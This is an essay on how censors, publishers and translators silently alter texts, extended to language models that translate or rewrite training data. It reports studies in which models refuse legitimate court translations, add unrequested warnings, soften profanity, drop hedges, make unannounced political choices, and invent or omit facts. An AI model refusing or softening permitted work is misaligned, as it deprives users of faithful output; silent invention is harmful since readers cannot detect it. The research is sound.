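Simone de Beauvoir's *Le deuxième sexe* (1949), a founding work of modern feminism, came out in English in 1953 as *The Second Sex*. Its translator, the zoologist Howard Parshley, left out roughly 10% of the text according to Salon's *The second-rate "Second Sex"* (2010), or about 15% according to a blog post by Lorcan Dempsey. Much of the missing material was about notable women in history, so English readers got fewer examples of what women had done.

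Parshley also obscured Beauvoir's philosophy. As an existentialist, she believed that people have no fixed nature and make themselves through their choices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Sex* discusses a key sentence from the end of her history section. In French, woman knows and chooses herself not as she exists for herself ("pour soi") but as man defines her. In Parshley's English, she makes her choices "not in accordance with her true nature in itself, but as man defines her". This gives women a true nature, the idea Beauvoir was arguing against. According to the abstract of the literary scholar Toril Moi's chapter *The adulteress wife* (2017), her 2002 essay showed that Parshley often turned existence into essence in this way. He also silently deleted sentences and parts of sentences.

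The publisher and the translator share the blame. Alfred and Blanche Knopf insisted on cuts, and Parshley complied without much enthusiasm, according to an essay in La Vie des idées, but somebody still had to choose what to cut. The philosopher Margaret Simons, who exposed the omissions in 1983, thought that women's history bored Parshley, according to Textbook History, a website that also mentions his defenders. The Knopfs' wish for a shorter book doesn't explain "true nature", which is no shorter than a correct translation. Parshley probably didn't recognize the technical term, which would make this an error rather than censorship, though it may have done more harm than some of the cuts.

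Beauvoir complained in a 1985 interview that the omissions suppressed "the whole philosophical aspect of the book" (quoted in Canadian Society for Continental Philosophy, *Simone de Beauvoir, The Second Sex*, 2012). She had asked Parshley to include her protest in the English edition, but he wrote in his preface that she had approved practically all the changes.

### State censors and cautious publishers

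Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 to 1975. For most of that time, publishers had to submit books to state censors, who could ban them or order changes. A 1966 law made submission voluntary in principle, but officials could still seize a book after it was printed, so cautious publishers had good reason to keep asking first. Censors objected to sex as well as politics, and Raymond Chandler's detective novel *The Big Sleep* lost sexual material in Spain. Publishers of George Orwell's work mostly followed orders, but took advantage of the censor's hesitations to keep as much of the original as they could.

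Censors also changed films through dubbing, with mixed results. In *Casablanca* (1942), a police captain reminds the American hero, Rick, that he "fought in Spain on the Loyalist side", meaning against Franco. In the Spanish dubbing, Rick had instead opposed the German annexation of Austria. He is still an anti-fascist, so the plot works and a Spanish audience would not notice that their own war was missing. The dubbing of *Mogambo* (1953) was clumsier. It turned a married couple into brother and sister to hide an adulterous affair, but like Gribben's "free slave", this created a new problem, because the couple's behaviour together now looked like incest.

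Finding and explaining such changes often takes both the censors' files and a comparison of the texts. Meseguer's *On the Translation of Books under the Francoist Regime* describes research that uses the censors' archive, compares texts, or does both. A censor's file can show which cuts the censor ordered, but not what the translator had already left out to avoid trouble. Comparing the texts reveals both kinds of cut but doesn't show who made them.

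In China, publishers often make the changes themselves, because the state holds them responsible for what they print. Hillary Clinton's memoir *Living History* came out there in 2003 with alterations she had not approved. She had introduced Harry Wu as a human rights activist who had spent 19 years as a political prisoner. The Chinese edition described him instead as a man the authorities had detained for spying. They had accused him of spying, so the description had some basis, but it replaced Clinton's account of him with the government's. Her American publisher protested and put accurate translations of the altered passages online.

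Clinton was famous enough for journalists to check her book, but many Western authors did not know that Chinese publishers had censored them, according to *Censorship and Conscience*, a 2015 report by the writers' organization PEN America. Others had agreed to cuts, including some that drew attention away from China's great famine. Alexa Olesen, who wrote the report, said in *Chinese Censorship of Western Books Is Now Normal. Where's the Outrage?* that she was surprised by how often books were censored, even seemingly innocuous ones, and by how little most people in the business cared.

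These cases differ in how much evidence they leave for later researchers. A state censor keeps files and tends to object to the same subjects in every book, so a researcher knows where to look. A publisher worried about sales may leave a few letters. A translator who cuts a page because it seems dull leaves no evidence except the gap, and translators differ in what they find dull, so a researcher can't predict which pages will be missing.

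### Censored books still on sale

Spain's 1978 constitution guaranteed freedom of expression, but it did not restore passages the censors had cut. *The Francoist censorship casts a long shadow* (2008) reported that Spanish bookshops were still selling translations from English made under the dictatorship. Jordi Cornellà-Detrell of the University of Glasgow made the same point about the Catalan and Spanish markets in *The Afterlife of Francoist Cultural Policies*. In *Franco's invisible legacy* (The Conversation, 2019), he added that publishers were reprinting expurgated texts of many world classics, often unknowingly, and that readers throughout the Spanish-speaking world had them. According to the University of Glasgow, Spain's Association for the Recovery of Historical Memory has formally asked the government to act.

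Censored translations can stay in print even if no one supports censorship. A publisher reissuing an old novel can reuse an existing translation, which costs much less than a new one. The old translation reads smoothly, with nothing to mark the cuts. Finding them requires comparing the whole book with the original, and a publisher has little reason to pay for that unless somebody complains. Because each book would need this comparison, it is also hard to estimate how many titles are affected.

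*The Second Sex* shows that a bad version can last just as long in a country without state censors. Thirty years passed before Simons described the cuts in Parshley's English translation. When Beauvoir read Simons's article, she wrote that she was "dismayed" and hoped for a new translation. But according to a passage by Moi that Dempsey quotes, the discovery had no effect on Random House, which owned the English rights. A new translation came out in 2009 in Britain and 2010 in the United States. Moi then argued that it was worse than Parshley's, even though it was complete.

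Anne Frank and Beauvoir are also unusually well studied. *From Manuscript to Memory*, a chapter on the diary in Italy, notes that scholars have given most attention to its first French, German and English versions. Translations into smaller languages get less scrutiny, and an ordinary thriller in translation may get none.

### What a corpus inherits

A developer who collects Spanish books for a corpus will therefore probably include some translations censored under Franco, and these would be hard to filter out. Choosing recent books would not help, because a 2015 reprint of a 1962 translation may be dated 2015. Removing duplicates would not help either. If ten reprints share one expurgated text, the program keeps one copy of it and cannot detect that a passage is missing from all ten.

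The English original may also be in the corpus, and a large model might learn the missing scene from it. But the model would have to connect the original to the translation and use what it learned in English when answering in Spanish. That seems more likely for a classic that critics have discussed in both languages than for a forgotten detective story.

Rewriting an expurgated translation adds a second layer of changes. A developer who checks the rewrite for faithfulness compares it with the translation, not the original, and may find no errors. Recording the translator and the year of the translation, as well as the reprint date, would at least identify the Spanish books that came from the years of censorship, but it would not have warned anyone about *The Second Sex*.

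### Do language models soften what they translate?

Language models now do much translation, and developers can use them to produce training text in languages that have too little of it. A model trained to avoid offensive language might soften a text without being asked.

The most careful test so far comes from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which uses language models to draft translations. Its criminal cases include detailed accounts of violence and sexual abuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the most severe passages from the court's public rulings and prepared each in German, French, Italian and English. They had five models translate and summarize the passages, running each request three times. Three other models judged the results by majority vote. The figures for translation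 are below.

| Model | Refused to translate | Added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma added a warning to 41.2% of its translations into English, about twice its rate for the other languages. Llama refused most often when translating into French. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. The passages were extreme, so the rates for ordinary court documents should be much lower. A clerk can easily delete a warning, but if a program put the translation straight into a corpus, the warning would become part of the text.

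Softening was much rarer. The judges flagged only 0.2% of Llama's translations for deliberately leaving out or toning down explicit details. Wuhrmann and colleagues did not treat this result as reliable, because the judges hardly ever agreed on which translations to flag. Their agreement score was 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low scores are common when almost every answer is "no", so Llama may really have softened very little. However, the judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each translation and could have missed later changes.

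The summaries were less faithful. One judge flagged 12.3% of Llama's, and the researchers read some themselves and found that the model sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence. A summary has to leave things out, so a model has more opportunity to drop the unpleasant parts. Maini and colleagues' rewriting prompts, which call for a classroom script or a dialogue, allow similar freedom.

Models sometimes soften swearing in translation. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, tested three fairly small models on four collections of social media posts in English and French. The human translators of all four had kept the swear words. Without special instructions, Gemma-2-9B tended to choose milder words. A French writer complained of a "réveil casse couille", roughly a ball-breaking start to the day, which Gemma translated as "a rough awakening".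 When translating into German, it turned a warning not to "fuck with Merica" into a request not to disturb America. When the prompt included the collection's translation rules, Gemma produced "a shitty wake-up" and a literal German obscenity.

Nishimwe and colleagues give examples but did not count how often Gemma did this. Telling a model to keep the profanity also had side effects. Gemma sometimes added swear words that were not in the source, and Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 8% of the posts in a collection, compared with at most 3% without the rules. The standard quality score barely differed between the softened and profane translations of the French complaint. "A rough awakening" scored 72.70 out of 100 and "a shitty wake-up" scored 73.02, a difference that the researchers consider negligible. A developer who relied on this score could miss the softening, as could one who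 relied on the similarity score that Shao and colleagues used for detoxified text.

Some automatic tests detect toxicity that a translator has added but not toxicity that a translator has removed. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, includes such a test. It flags only translations that are more toxic than their sources, so a system that made every insult polite would pass. This makes sense for a company that doesn't want its product to insult people.

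The flattening may extend beyond swearing. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) compared the politeness of translations from English with that of texts by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. More of the translations were close to neutral, and few were very rude or very polite. But the native speakers had written different texts, so some of the difference may come from the English originals.

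Human translators can be more cautious than a model. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* examined two films and found that the professional subtitles most often deleted swearing and taboo expressions, whereas ChatGPT most often translated them with equally taboo ones. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* found the reverse in Nawal El Saadawi's *Woman at Point Zero*, a feminist novel about an Egyptian prostitute awaiting execution. The two models tended to weaken or misread expressions that the human translator had conveyed. That sample was small, and the paper gives its size as 20 expressions in one place and 50 in another. The two studies suggest that softening depends more on the languages, the kind of text and what the human translator's employer will accept than on whether a machine does the translation.

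Researchers have studied political slant in machine translation more than political softening. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites earlier work that found a leftward bias in translations from Hebrew to English and a rightward bias from English to Hebrew, though not in every model. For their own experiment, Gorovaia et al. asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked which language the user meant more often than the others did, but models frequently picked one without asking. Excluding English, they picked Russian most often. The experiment shows that models will make a political judgment during a routine translation, often without telling the user. It doesn't show that they soften political text, because choosing a language is different from toning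 down a speech.

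## How much machine rewriting omits and invents

A similarity score can miss an error like "free slave". A more thorough way to measure faithfulness is to break the source into key points, short statements such as "the man from Ohio is free". A checker, usually another language model, then looks for each point in the rewrite and marks it as supported, omitted or contradicted. If a rewrite keeps 17 of a page's 20 key points, drops two and contradicts one, then 85% are supported, 10% omitted and 5% contradicted.

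The result depends on which claims the checker lists. A list of only a page's main claims won't reveal a missing date. The count also measures only whether the source's claims appear in the rewrite, so a rewrite that keeps them all can add any number of falsehoods without lowering its score. To find those, the checker must also list the rewrite's claims and look for each one in the source.

### Rewarding a model for faithfulness

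Zichun Yu and Chenyan Xiong counted key points in 30,000 web pages to compare their method, *RePro*, with two older ways of rewriting for quality. WRAP prompts Mistral 7B, a small model, for a diverse paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. ReWire prompts the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to treat the page as a draft, plan improvements and write a version at least as long.

RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points, and its omission rate was up to 92% lower than those of the other two methods. Where the gap was largest, the other method omitted about 12 points for every one that RePro omitted.

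RePro starts from a model with only one or four billion parameters and trains it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of a page, a program scores them, and training makes versions like the above-average ones more likely. The score for each version is

reward = 3 × (quality of the rewrite − quality of the page) + meaning + structure + length

The quality marks come from DataMan, a model that rates text out of 5. Each of the other three terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a test and 0 if it fails. The meaning test requires a similarity score of at least 0.65. The structure test checks that the layout stays the same; for example, a list must remain a list. The length test allows the rewrite to be up to 25% longer than the page.

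One extra quality point adds as much reward as passing all three tests, so a model could become less faithful but more polished without losing reward. In practice, quality and faithfulness rose together during training. The length test sets no minimum, so the meaning test has to prevent most omissions. The 95% is more convincing because none of the tests counts key points, so the rewriter had not trained to do well on that measure.

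Yu and Xiong also trained a rewriter without the three faithfulness tests in its reward. Its quality scores rose quickly, but its scores on all three tests fell sharply. They then trained small language models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text and gave them 22 tests, scored so that 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.217 with the full method, 0.195 when the rewriter was trained for quality alone, and 0.189 with original pages only. Removing the faithfulness rewards therefore eliminated most of the benefit of rewriting.

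Describing the rewards in a prompt, instead of training with them, raised the average score only from 0.198 to 0.199. These scores measure what the trained models could do, not how much the rewriter omitted, but they are discouraging for Maini and colleagues' pipeline, which relied on written instructions to keep every idea.

Faithfulness did not help on every test. Among the models with 1.4 billion parameters, the one trained with ReWire's pages scored highest on world knowledge. Yu and Xiong suggest that Llama 70B added facts from its own memory, and such additions can evidently be useful when they are true.

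### Five facts about Gallipoli

One of the pages Yu and Xiong print lists five facts about Gallipoli, where British and colonial forces attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1915. The first four are the location, the attack, the campaign's other name (the Dardanelles Campaign) and the Allied withdrawal, with a mention of ANZAC Day, when Australia and New Zealand remember their war dead. The fifth is the number of deaths: 43,000 for Britain, 15,000 for France, 8,700 for Australia, 2,700 for New Zealand and 1,370 for India. The table shows what six rewriters did with the page.

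| Rewriter | Other facts kept (of 4) | Death figures kept (of 5) | Main change or addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | 4 | 5, as "casualties" | "Initial advances" by the Allies |
| The same 4B model before training | 4 | 5, as "casualties" | No new facts |
| WRAP | 4 | 5 | The campaign as "a symbol of bravery and sacrifice" |
| ReWire | 4 | 5 | The outbreak of the war, three battles and Churchill's resignation |
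| RePro without faithfulness rewards | 4 | 5, as "estimates ranging from" | A false starting date |
| RePro with a different quality reward | 2 | 0 | "Loss of life on both sides" |

ReWire would score very well on a count of key points here, although most of its text is new. Many of the additions are true, and some readers would prefer its version to the bare list. But it wrongly names Mustafa Kemal as the leader of the Ottoman forces. He commanded only one division at the time of the landings.

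The rewriter without faithfulness rewards made a plainer mistake by dating the start of the operation to May 19, 1915. The landings began on April 25, the date the rewrite later gives for ANZAC Day. It also wrote that the Allies wanted to "liberate" Constantinople, the Ottoman capital, from Turkish control. That word implies that the Allies were in the right, although the original page was neutral and nobody had asked this model to teach values.

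RePro's errors are smaller and probably harder for an automatic check to catch. It uses the word "casualties," which normally includes the wounded and missing, so a reader can no longer tell that 43,000 British soldiers died. It also adds "initial advances" that are not in the source. Yu and Xiong nevertheless write that RePro "strictly adheres to the original content and structure" in this example. The untrained model arguably did better here, which is a reason not to judge the methods by one page.

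The last rewriter was trained with a reward from a classifier that selects good web pages. It learned to write in an academic tone, which scored highly, and it described the page instead of restating it. Its text refers to "a detailed account of the casualties" but gives no figures. It also wrongly mentions deaths on both sides, when the page counts only the Allied dead.

### Missing numbers and names

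A program can check for missing numbers and names by searching for them. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a study of whether journals can detect AI-written text. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, which produced 91,953 usable rewrites. Each model compressed the abstract into bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract for general readers without seeing the original again.

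The rewrites kept an average of 74.8% to 90.4% of the numbers, depending on the model, and 70.4% to 87.0% of capitalized terms, a rough stand-in for names. These averages are too high because an abstract with no numbers counted as having kept them all, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Excluding those abstracts would lower the range for numbers to roughly 63% to 86%. The same correction would lower the range for capitalized terms to about 66% to 85%.

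Exact matching is strict, though, and counts a number as lost if a rewrite turns 0.37 into 37%. A human writer might also leave some figures out of an abstract for general readers. For every model, at most half of the rewrites lost any numbers, and the rest kept them all or had none to keep. Lack of space was probably not the main cause, because 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than their originals.

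Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, had the lowest average for capitalized terms, and Qwen2.5, from 2024, had the highest. The models' average similarity scores ranged from about 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.11 for pairs of unrelated abstracts. A developer who checked only similarity would have little reason to suspect that so many numbers were missing.

### Inventions in medical text

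Inventions are harder to find, because a checker has to consider everything in the rewrite. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, checked part of a French medical corpus of 13.6 million rewritten documents. They wanted the rewrites to contain more medical terms, and their prompt forbade the model to invent medical facts or values.

A second model compared 501 of the rewrites with their sources. It flagged 9.0% for invented facts, 3.6% for changed relations between clinical facts, and 1.6% for altered negation, an error that could turn "no fever" into "fever". In all, 10.4% had at least one of these errors. The audit did not count omissions.

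The researchers read every rewrite that the second model had flagged for inventions and agreed with most of the flags. They don't report reading the ones it passed, so the audit may have missed some errors. Also, a third of the sample came from Wikipedia, which supplied only about 0.2% of the rewritten documents. The rewriter sometimes made up a whole clinical story when its source was thin or messy, and ordinary web pages are more likely to be thin or messy than Wikipedia articles. So the true rate for the corpus could well be higher than 9%.

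Even an example that Huang and colleagues chose to print contains additions. The source is narrated by a newborn girl with a blocked nose and a heart defect, who complains of tubes everywhere and constant beeping. The rewrite turns this into a specialist's note that specifies intubation and lines into her veins and adds strict bed rest. The girl's story mentions none of these, although the researchers describe the medical content as preserved. The rewrite also drops her remark that her parents love her and always will, because the prompt called for removing non-medical material.

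*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) found that models invented details more often in a related task. One model retold each case from 1,000 medical exam questions in a clinical voice and in two patient voices. One patient spoke about money and work, and the other about family and tradition. Eleven other models then rewrote the accounts as clinical case descriptions, with instructions to keep every number and symptom and add nothing.

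In 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts, the models stated an age that the patient had not given, with a median error of eight years. About half the accounts gave an age in figures, so the rate among the rest was probably much higher. The models also invented at least one vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of the rewrites for patients who spoke about money and work, 19% for those who spoke about family and tradition, and 8% for the clinical accounts. Of the invented values, 12% matched the original exam question, which suggests that the models had memorized the textbook case.

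The rewrites also omitted more facts when the accounts were in a patient's voice. They kept 84% and 81% of the facts in the two patient voices, compared with 96% in the clinical accounts. A model wrote all these accounts, so they may not resemble the way real patients talk. Still, the difference suggests that a rewriter may lose more from writing that is far from its usual style.

Despite these errors, the models did 3.9 percentage points better on the patients' accounts when they used their own rewrites to answer the exam questions than when they answered directly. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, so more careful rewriting might have helped more.

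The choice of rewriter can greatly affect accuracy. In the same study, the share of patient rewrites with inventions ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. When Huang and colleagues tried 19 model configurations before choosing a rewriter, a judge model's average scores for factual accuracy ranged from 1.88 to 4.77 out of 5. The rewriter they chose averaged 4.71, so a rewriter with a high average score can still invent material in nearly a tenth of the documents.

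### Doubts that disappear

A rewrite can keep a claim but change how certain it sounds. Huang and colleagues found hedged statements that had become confident, and in one case the change reversed a prescribing guideline. Nakajima and Mizuno had two people compare 80 rewrites with the original abstracts, and one noticed that cautious words tended to disappear. One rewrite, for example, dropped the word "weakly" from the description of an increase.

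The same thing happens in one of RePro's examples, where a candidate in a job interview answers a programming question with "i THINK" and the rewrite presents the answer as plain fact. The answer is correct, so the change doesn't harm readers who only want the answer. But if many rewrites do this, the training text will contain fewer examples of people admitting that they are unsure. None of these researchers measured how often it happens. A key-point check could also miss it, because a rewrite that drops "weakly" still includes the increase.

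### Facts that a model disbelieves

A rewriting model might also change a page because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to write up as sentences. Some sets were true, and in others the researchers had swapped names, dates or places. One altered set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620, instead.

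Such corrections were too rare to affect the averages much. A judge model rated the sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.49 when the facts were true and 4.44 when the researchers had altered them. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

One reason may be that the models often didn't know the facts. Even the best model correctly classified only 54% of the sets as true, altered or fictional, when guessing would give about 33%. But the larger models were nearly as faithful to the sets they considered altered (4.92) as to those they considered true (4.94). Disbelief therefore seems to be a minor cause of errors, at least in short, simple sentences.

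The choice of judge mattered more. When Kochelka and colleagues replaced their preferred judge, Kimi K3, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the penalty for altered facts more than tripled, to 0.177. DeepSeek also agreed with human ratings much less than Kimi did. This is a reason for caution about other figures that depend on a model's judgment, including the 9.0% in the medical audit.

### What carries over to rewriting for values

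None of these researchers had a model rewrite text to teach values, so their error rates don't directly apply to that task. Llama 3.1 8B, using a template for middle-school pupils, might make more errors or fewer. The likely causes of the errors are a better guide than the rates.

One cause of invention is a format that requires details the source lacks. A clinical case description normally begins with the patient's age, so a model that doesn't have one may make it up. Rewriting to teach values can create the same problem. A refusal dialogue needs a harmful request, even if the source contains only an opinion. A parent's explanation of a terrible picture needs a motive, and the rewrite of the Duluth postcard supplied one that was not in the caption. Maini and colleagues' program chose templates at random, which makes it more likely that a page will lack something the format requires.

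Rewriting in stages is also risky. If Nakajima and Mizuno's models left a number out of their bullet points, they could restore it only by guessing. Llama wrote the Moral Education articles from the refusal dialogues alone, so it too could only guess at anything the dialogues left out.

A developer could train a rewriter with Yu and Xiong's method, replacing the quality score with a safety score. If the safety classifier gives high scores to vague reassurance, like that in the Gallipoli rewrite without figures, the rewriter may learn to produce it. The faithfulness tests would limit this, but they would conflict with a safety score more often than with a quality score, because improving a page's prose seldom requires removing its main claims.

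Omissions are harder to judge when some of them are intentional. Suppose a page about a riot contains a racial insult and the number of people killed. A good rewrite might drop the insult and should keep the number, but an ordinary key-point count doesn't distinguish between the two omissions. Before seeing the rewrites, developers would need to decide which points can be omitted, since an omission is easy to excuse afterwards. They could then report how many of the other points the rewrites kept.

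The test of disbelief is only mildly reassuring here. A model that faithfully repeats a wrong date may still soften a slur or a conspiracy theory, because treating a statement as objectionable is different from treating it as false. Maini and colleagues' prompts also did not rule out such softening.

### Small error rates in a large corpus

Even a low error rate can affect many pages. Suppose every page has 20 key points, and each point has an independent 95% chance of surviving the rewrite. The average page would lose one point, and only about 36% of pages would keep all 20.

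Suppose a developer rewrites 100 million pages, roughly the size of SafeWeb if its pages averaged 1,000 tokens. If 1% of the rewrites contained an invented fact, that would be a million pages. At the 9% rate in the medical audit, it would be nine million. These figures only illustrate scale, since nobody has measured the rate for SafeWeb.

If a rewrite introduces an isolated error about a famous event, such as the date of May 19 for Gallipoli, a model will probably still learn the correct fact from other pages, but it may not if the event is obscure. A larger corpus doesn't fix errors that all change the text in the same direction, such as the removal of words like "weakly", because it only gives the model more examples of them.

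## Silent changes, lost attribution and backlash

When a model drops the word "weakly", the rewrite has no gap, so readers have no reason to look for the missing word. Publishers have also changed books without marking the changes. Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) is a novel about censorship in which firemen burn books. In January 1967 its American publisher, Ballantine Books, brought out a paperback for high schools, the "Bal-Hi" edition, with about a hundred silent changes.

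According to Barrett's (2011) bibliography of the editions of *Fahrenheit 451*, Ballantine told Bradbury about the new line of schoolbooks but altered the text without involving him. The editors mostly removed mild oaths such as "Good God", "damn shame" and "to hell with it". Their cuts were inconsistent. They deleted "drunk" on one page but left it on the next, and they cut "to hell with it" from one sentence but kept "your sex and heroin" in the same sentence.

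One change damaged a central speech, in which Beatty, the fire chief, explains to the hero, Montag, how book burning began. He says that a bigger market meant less controversy, and he mocks minorities "with their navels to be kept clean". The editors changed "navels" to "ears". Barrett objects that this removes almost all the meaning, presumably because fussing over one's navel suggests self-absorption, whereas everyone washes their ears. Ballantine made the change to sell more copies to schools, in a speech about publishers who soften books to increase sales.

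Barrett also argues that without the swearing, readers notice less of Montag's growing anger, which drives the plot. That may be true of some scenes, but a hundred changes in a novel of 50,000 words is about two for every three pages, and the story is the same in both versions. That is also why readers would have had trouble noticing the changes.

### How the school text replaced the ordinary one

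For several years Ballantine sold both versions. It had reset only the altered words for the school edition, so the two matched almost line for line. In 1976 it accidentally used the school text for its ordinary paperback too. From April 1976 until October 1979, when Ballantine published a newly typeset version, every printing of the ordinary paperback that Barrett lists had the altered text.

Popular accounts, including Reason's *Fahrenheit 451 Was Once Sanitized for Public Schools*, date the replacement to 1973. Barrett checked each printing and marked none of the ordinary ones before 1976 as altered, so 1976 is more reliable. The last school printing came out in October 1973, which may explain the confusion.

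The accident also removed the only clues that the text was meant for schools. The school edition had "Bal-Hi" on the cover and opened with a note to teachers and parents. The 1976 paperback had neither. Its back cover advertised "the world's great science-fiction classic", and its printing history went back to 1953.

Students and teachers at two high schools eventually compared their classroom copies with earlier printings and wrote to Bradbury about the differences. His publisher had never told him about the changes, and he didn't learn of them until 1979, according to University of Illinois Press' *Bradbury and "dangerous" books*. He demanded the original text back, and Judy-Lynn del Rey, a new editor at Ballantine, had the whole book reset. "There is more than one way to burn a book," Bradbury wrote in an afterword for the reset edition.

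In that afterword Bradbury complained that editors had censored "some seventy-five separate sections", whereas Barrett counts about a hundred altered words and phrases. The two figures probably don't conflict, since one section could contain several alterations. Bradbury also thought the editors had worked "bit by bit" over the years, but Barrett, who examined the printings, describes a single altered version dating from January 1967.

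### Blacked-out words in Irvine

In 1992 a middle-school teacher in Irvine, California, gave her eighth-grade pupils copies of *Fahrenheit 451* with scores of words blacked out, mostly "hell" and "damn", according to The Seattle Times' *Damn! Eighth-Graders Get Burning Example Of Censorship*. The copies dated from 1986, after Ballantine had restored the swearing, but an earlier class had crossed it out again at the teacher's request. Pupils said she had read them parts of Bradbury's afterword and told them she disagreed with him.

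The black marks made the pupils curious, and several worked hard to figure out each hidden word. One 14-year-old found an unmarked copy, expected something terrible, and was surprised to find words he heard every day. When the teacher told pupils with unmarked copies to cross out the words themselves, the boy decided not to.

Critics had predicted this effect long before. In 1807 Charles and Mary Lamb published *Tales from Shakespeare*, a retelling for children. In the preface they told girls that parts of the plays were unsuitable for them until they were older. Yarn quotes a reviewer who called this "a stimulus to juvenile curiosity". The women in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club refused marked copies partly for this reason. A visible change can also look silly. In the 1890s a professor at Queen's College, London, had his students cross out a word in *Macbeth* and write "thou" above it,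 so that Lady Macbeth cried, "Out thou spot."

An editor who wants readers not to think about a word therefore has a practical reason to hide its removal. But readers who don't know a word is missing can't object or look for an unaltered copy. The Irvine pupils could do both, because they could see that words had been blacked out. The school stopped using the books after a newspaper asked about them.

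The black marks were visible, but they did not prompt a quick protest. The teacher had received the books several years earlier, and the principal said no parent had complained to him before. Earlier classes may have seen the marks and accepted them.

### Two different complaints

Some readers object to a change and others to its concealment. The American book clubs of the 1980s, which sold paperbacks to pupils through their teachers, help to separate these complaints. Bridgman (1984), in *A.L.A. Study of Book-Club Alterations Prompts Shifts in Policy*, reports that the largest club, Scholastic, had been altering some of its books since the early 1960s. It retitled one novel and replaced "bastards" with "creeps" in the text. Its editors estimated that they changed about 2% of the club's books, but investigators from the American Library Association (ALA) found more extensive changes.

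Unlike Ballantine, Scholastic had the authors' permission, though some authors felt they had to agree or lose the sale. Judy Blume and Norma Klein refused. Scholastic's editors said they didn't print a notice because students disliked the idea that somebody had edited their books.

A rival club run by Xerox also altered books, but labelled each one "abridged" or an "edited school book-club edition". Readers could therefore see that a book had been changed, but the ALA still counted Xerox's changes as expurgation.

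Scholastic had also advertised some altered books as winners of an ALA award. Sutton, in *Presto, change-o*, recalls serving on the committee that objected. Scholastic argued that a book altered by its own author was still the winner, and some committee members agreed. But the judges had read a different text, and buyers who trusted the award would not have known. In 1984 Scholastic agreed to drop the award from those books, print a notice of the changes on the title page, and phase out expurgation in its teenage club.

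Alan Gribben announced and explained his substitution in the NewSouth edition of *Huckleberry Finn*, and it still caused an outcry. Disclosure probably made the protest larger, because more people knew about the change. Ballantine's readers didn't know about its changes, and they didn't complain for about twelve years. A publisher who only wants to avoid trouble will therefore be tempted to keep quiet, even though open changes are fairer to readers.

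### What bans do to readership

Researchers have measured a similar backlash against book bans. Sabari Rajan Karmegam of George Mason University and his colleagues used library loans from 38 states to compare banned books with similar unbanned ones. After the bans, loans of the 25 most-banned titles rose by 12% relative to the unbanned books, according to the university's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025). An earlier summary by infoDOCKET (2023) puts the rise at 11% in states that had not banned the book and leaned the other way politically from those that had. Lesser-known authors often gained.

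The researchers also had borrowing records from Seattle's public library and schools. According to Library Journal's *Book Bans in American Libraries*, the increase there came from children who had not previously borrowed books about race or gender identity. This fits the reviewer's fear of children's curiosity, although Seattle may not be typical of places where schools ban books.

The most-banned titles also got the most publicity. The data included more than 1,500 banned books, and a book whose ban never reached the news may simply have lost readers. A rise in loans across a state also doesn't help a child whose only library has removed the book.

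The study covered bans, not expurgated editions, but it suggests why silent changes are so effective. People could seek out a banned book because they had heard about the ban. Readers in 1977 had no reason to look for the full *Fahrenheit 451*, because the copy in the shop appeared to be complete.

### Misquoted and misdated

The altered paperbacks could also mislead people who never noticed that a swear word was missing. Someone quoting Beatty's speech from a 1976 copy would write "ears" and might date the quotation to 1953, based on the printing history. The quotation would look accurate, but Bradbury didn't write "ears" there, and no edition before 1967 had it.

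Authors can cause the same mistake by revising their own books. Barrett gives the example of the critic F. R. Leavis, who praised Henry James's early novel *Roderick Hudson* for signs of the master James would become. The novel dates from the 1870s, but Leavis was quoting a version James had rewritten as a master some three decades later.

A rewritten web page can mislead a language model in similar ways. The examples in this table are invented.

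| What the page loses | Original page | Rewrite | What a model might get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A signed review calls a film "a waste of talent" | "The film wastes its talented cast" | It gives one critic's opinion as a fact |
| Date | A page from 1998 mentions "last year's flood" | "A recent flood" | It places the flood decades too late |
| Quotation | A mayor says, "I won't resign" | The mayor said, "I have no plans to resign" | It quotes a weaker promise that the mayor never made |
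| Period wording | A letter from 1935 mentions "the wireless" | "The radio" | It thinks that the writer used the modern word |

The changed quotation is perhaps the worst of these, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are exact. An instruction to make every sentence gentler doesn't clearly exempt quotations, and Maini and colleagues' templates don't add an exemption. Removing the marks and paraphrasing would also lose the mayor's words, but it wouldn't present the model's wording as a direct quotation.

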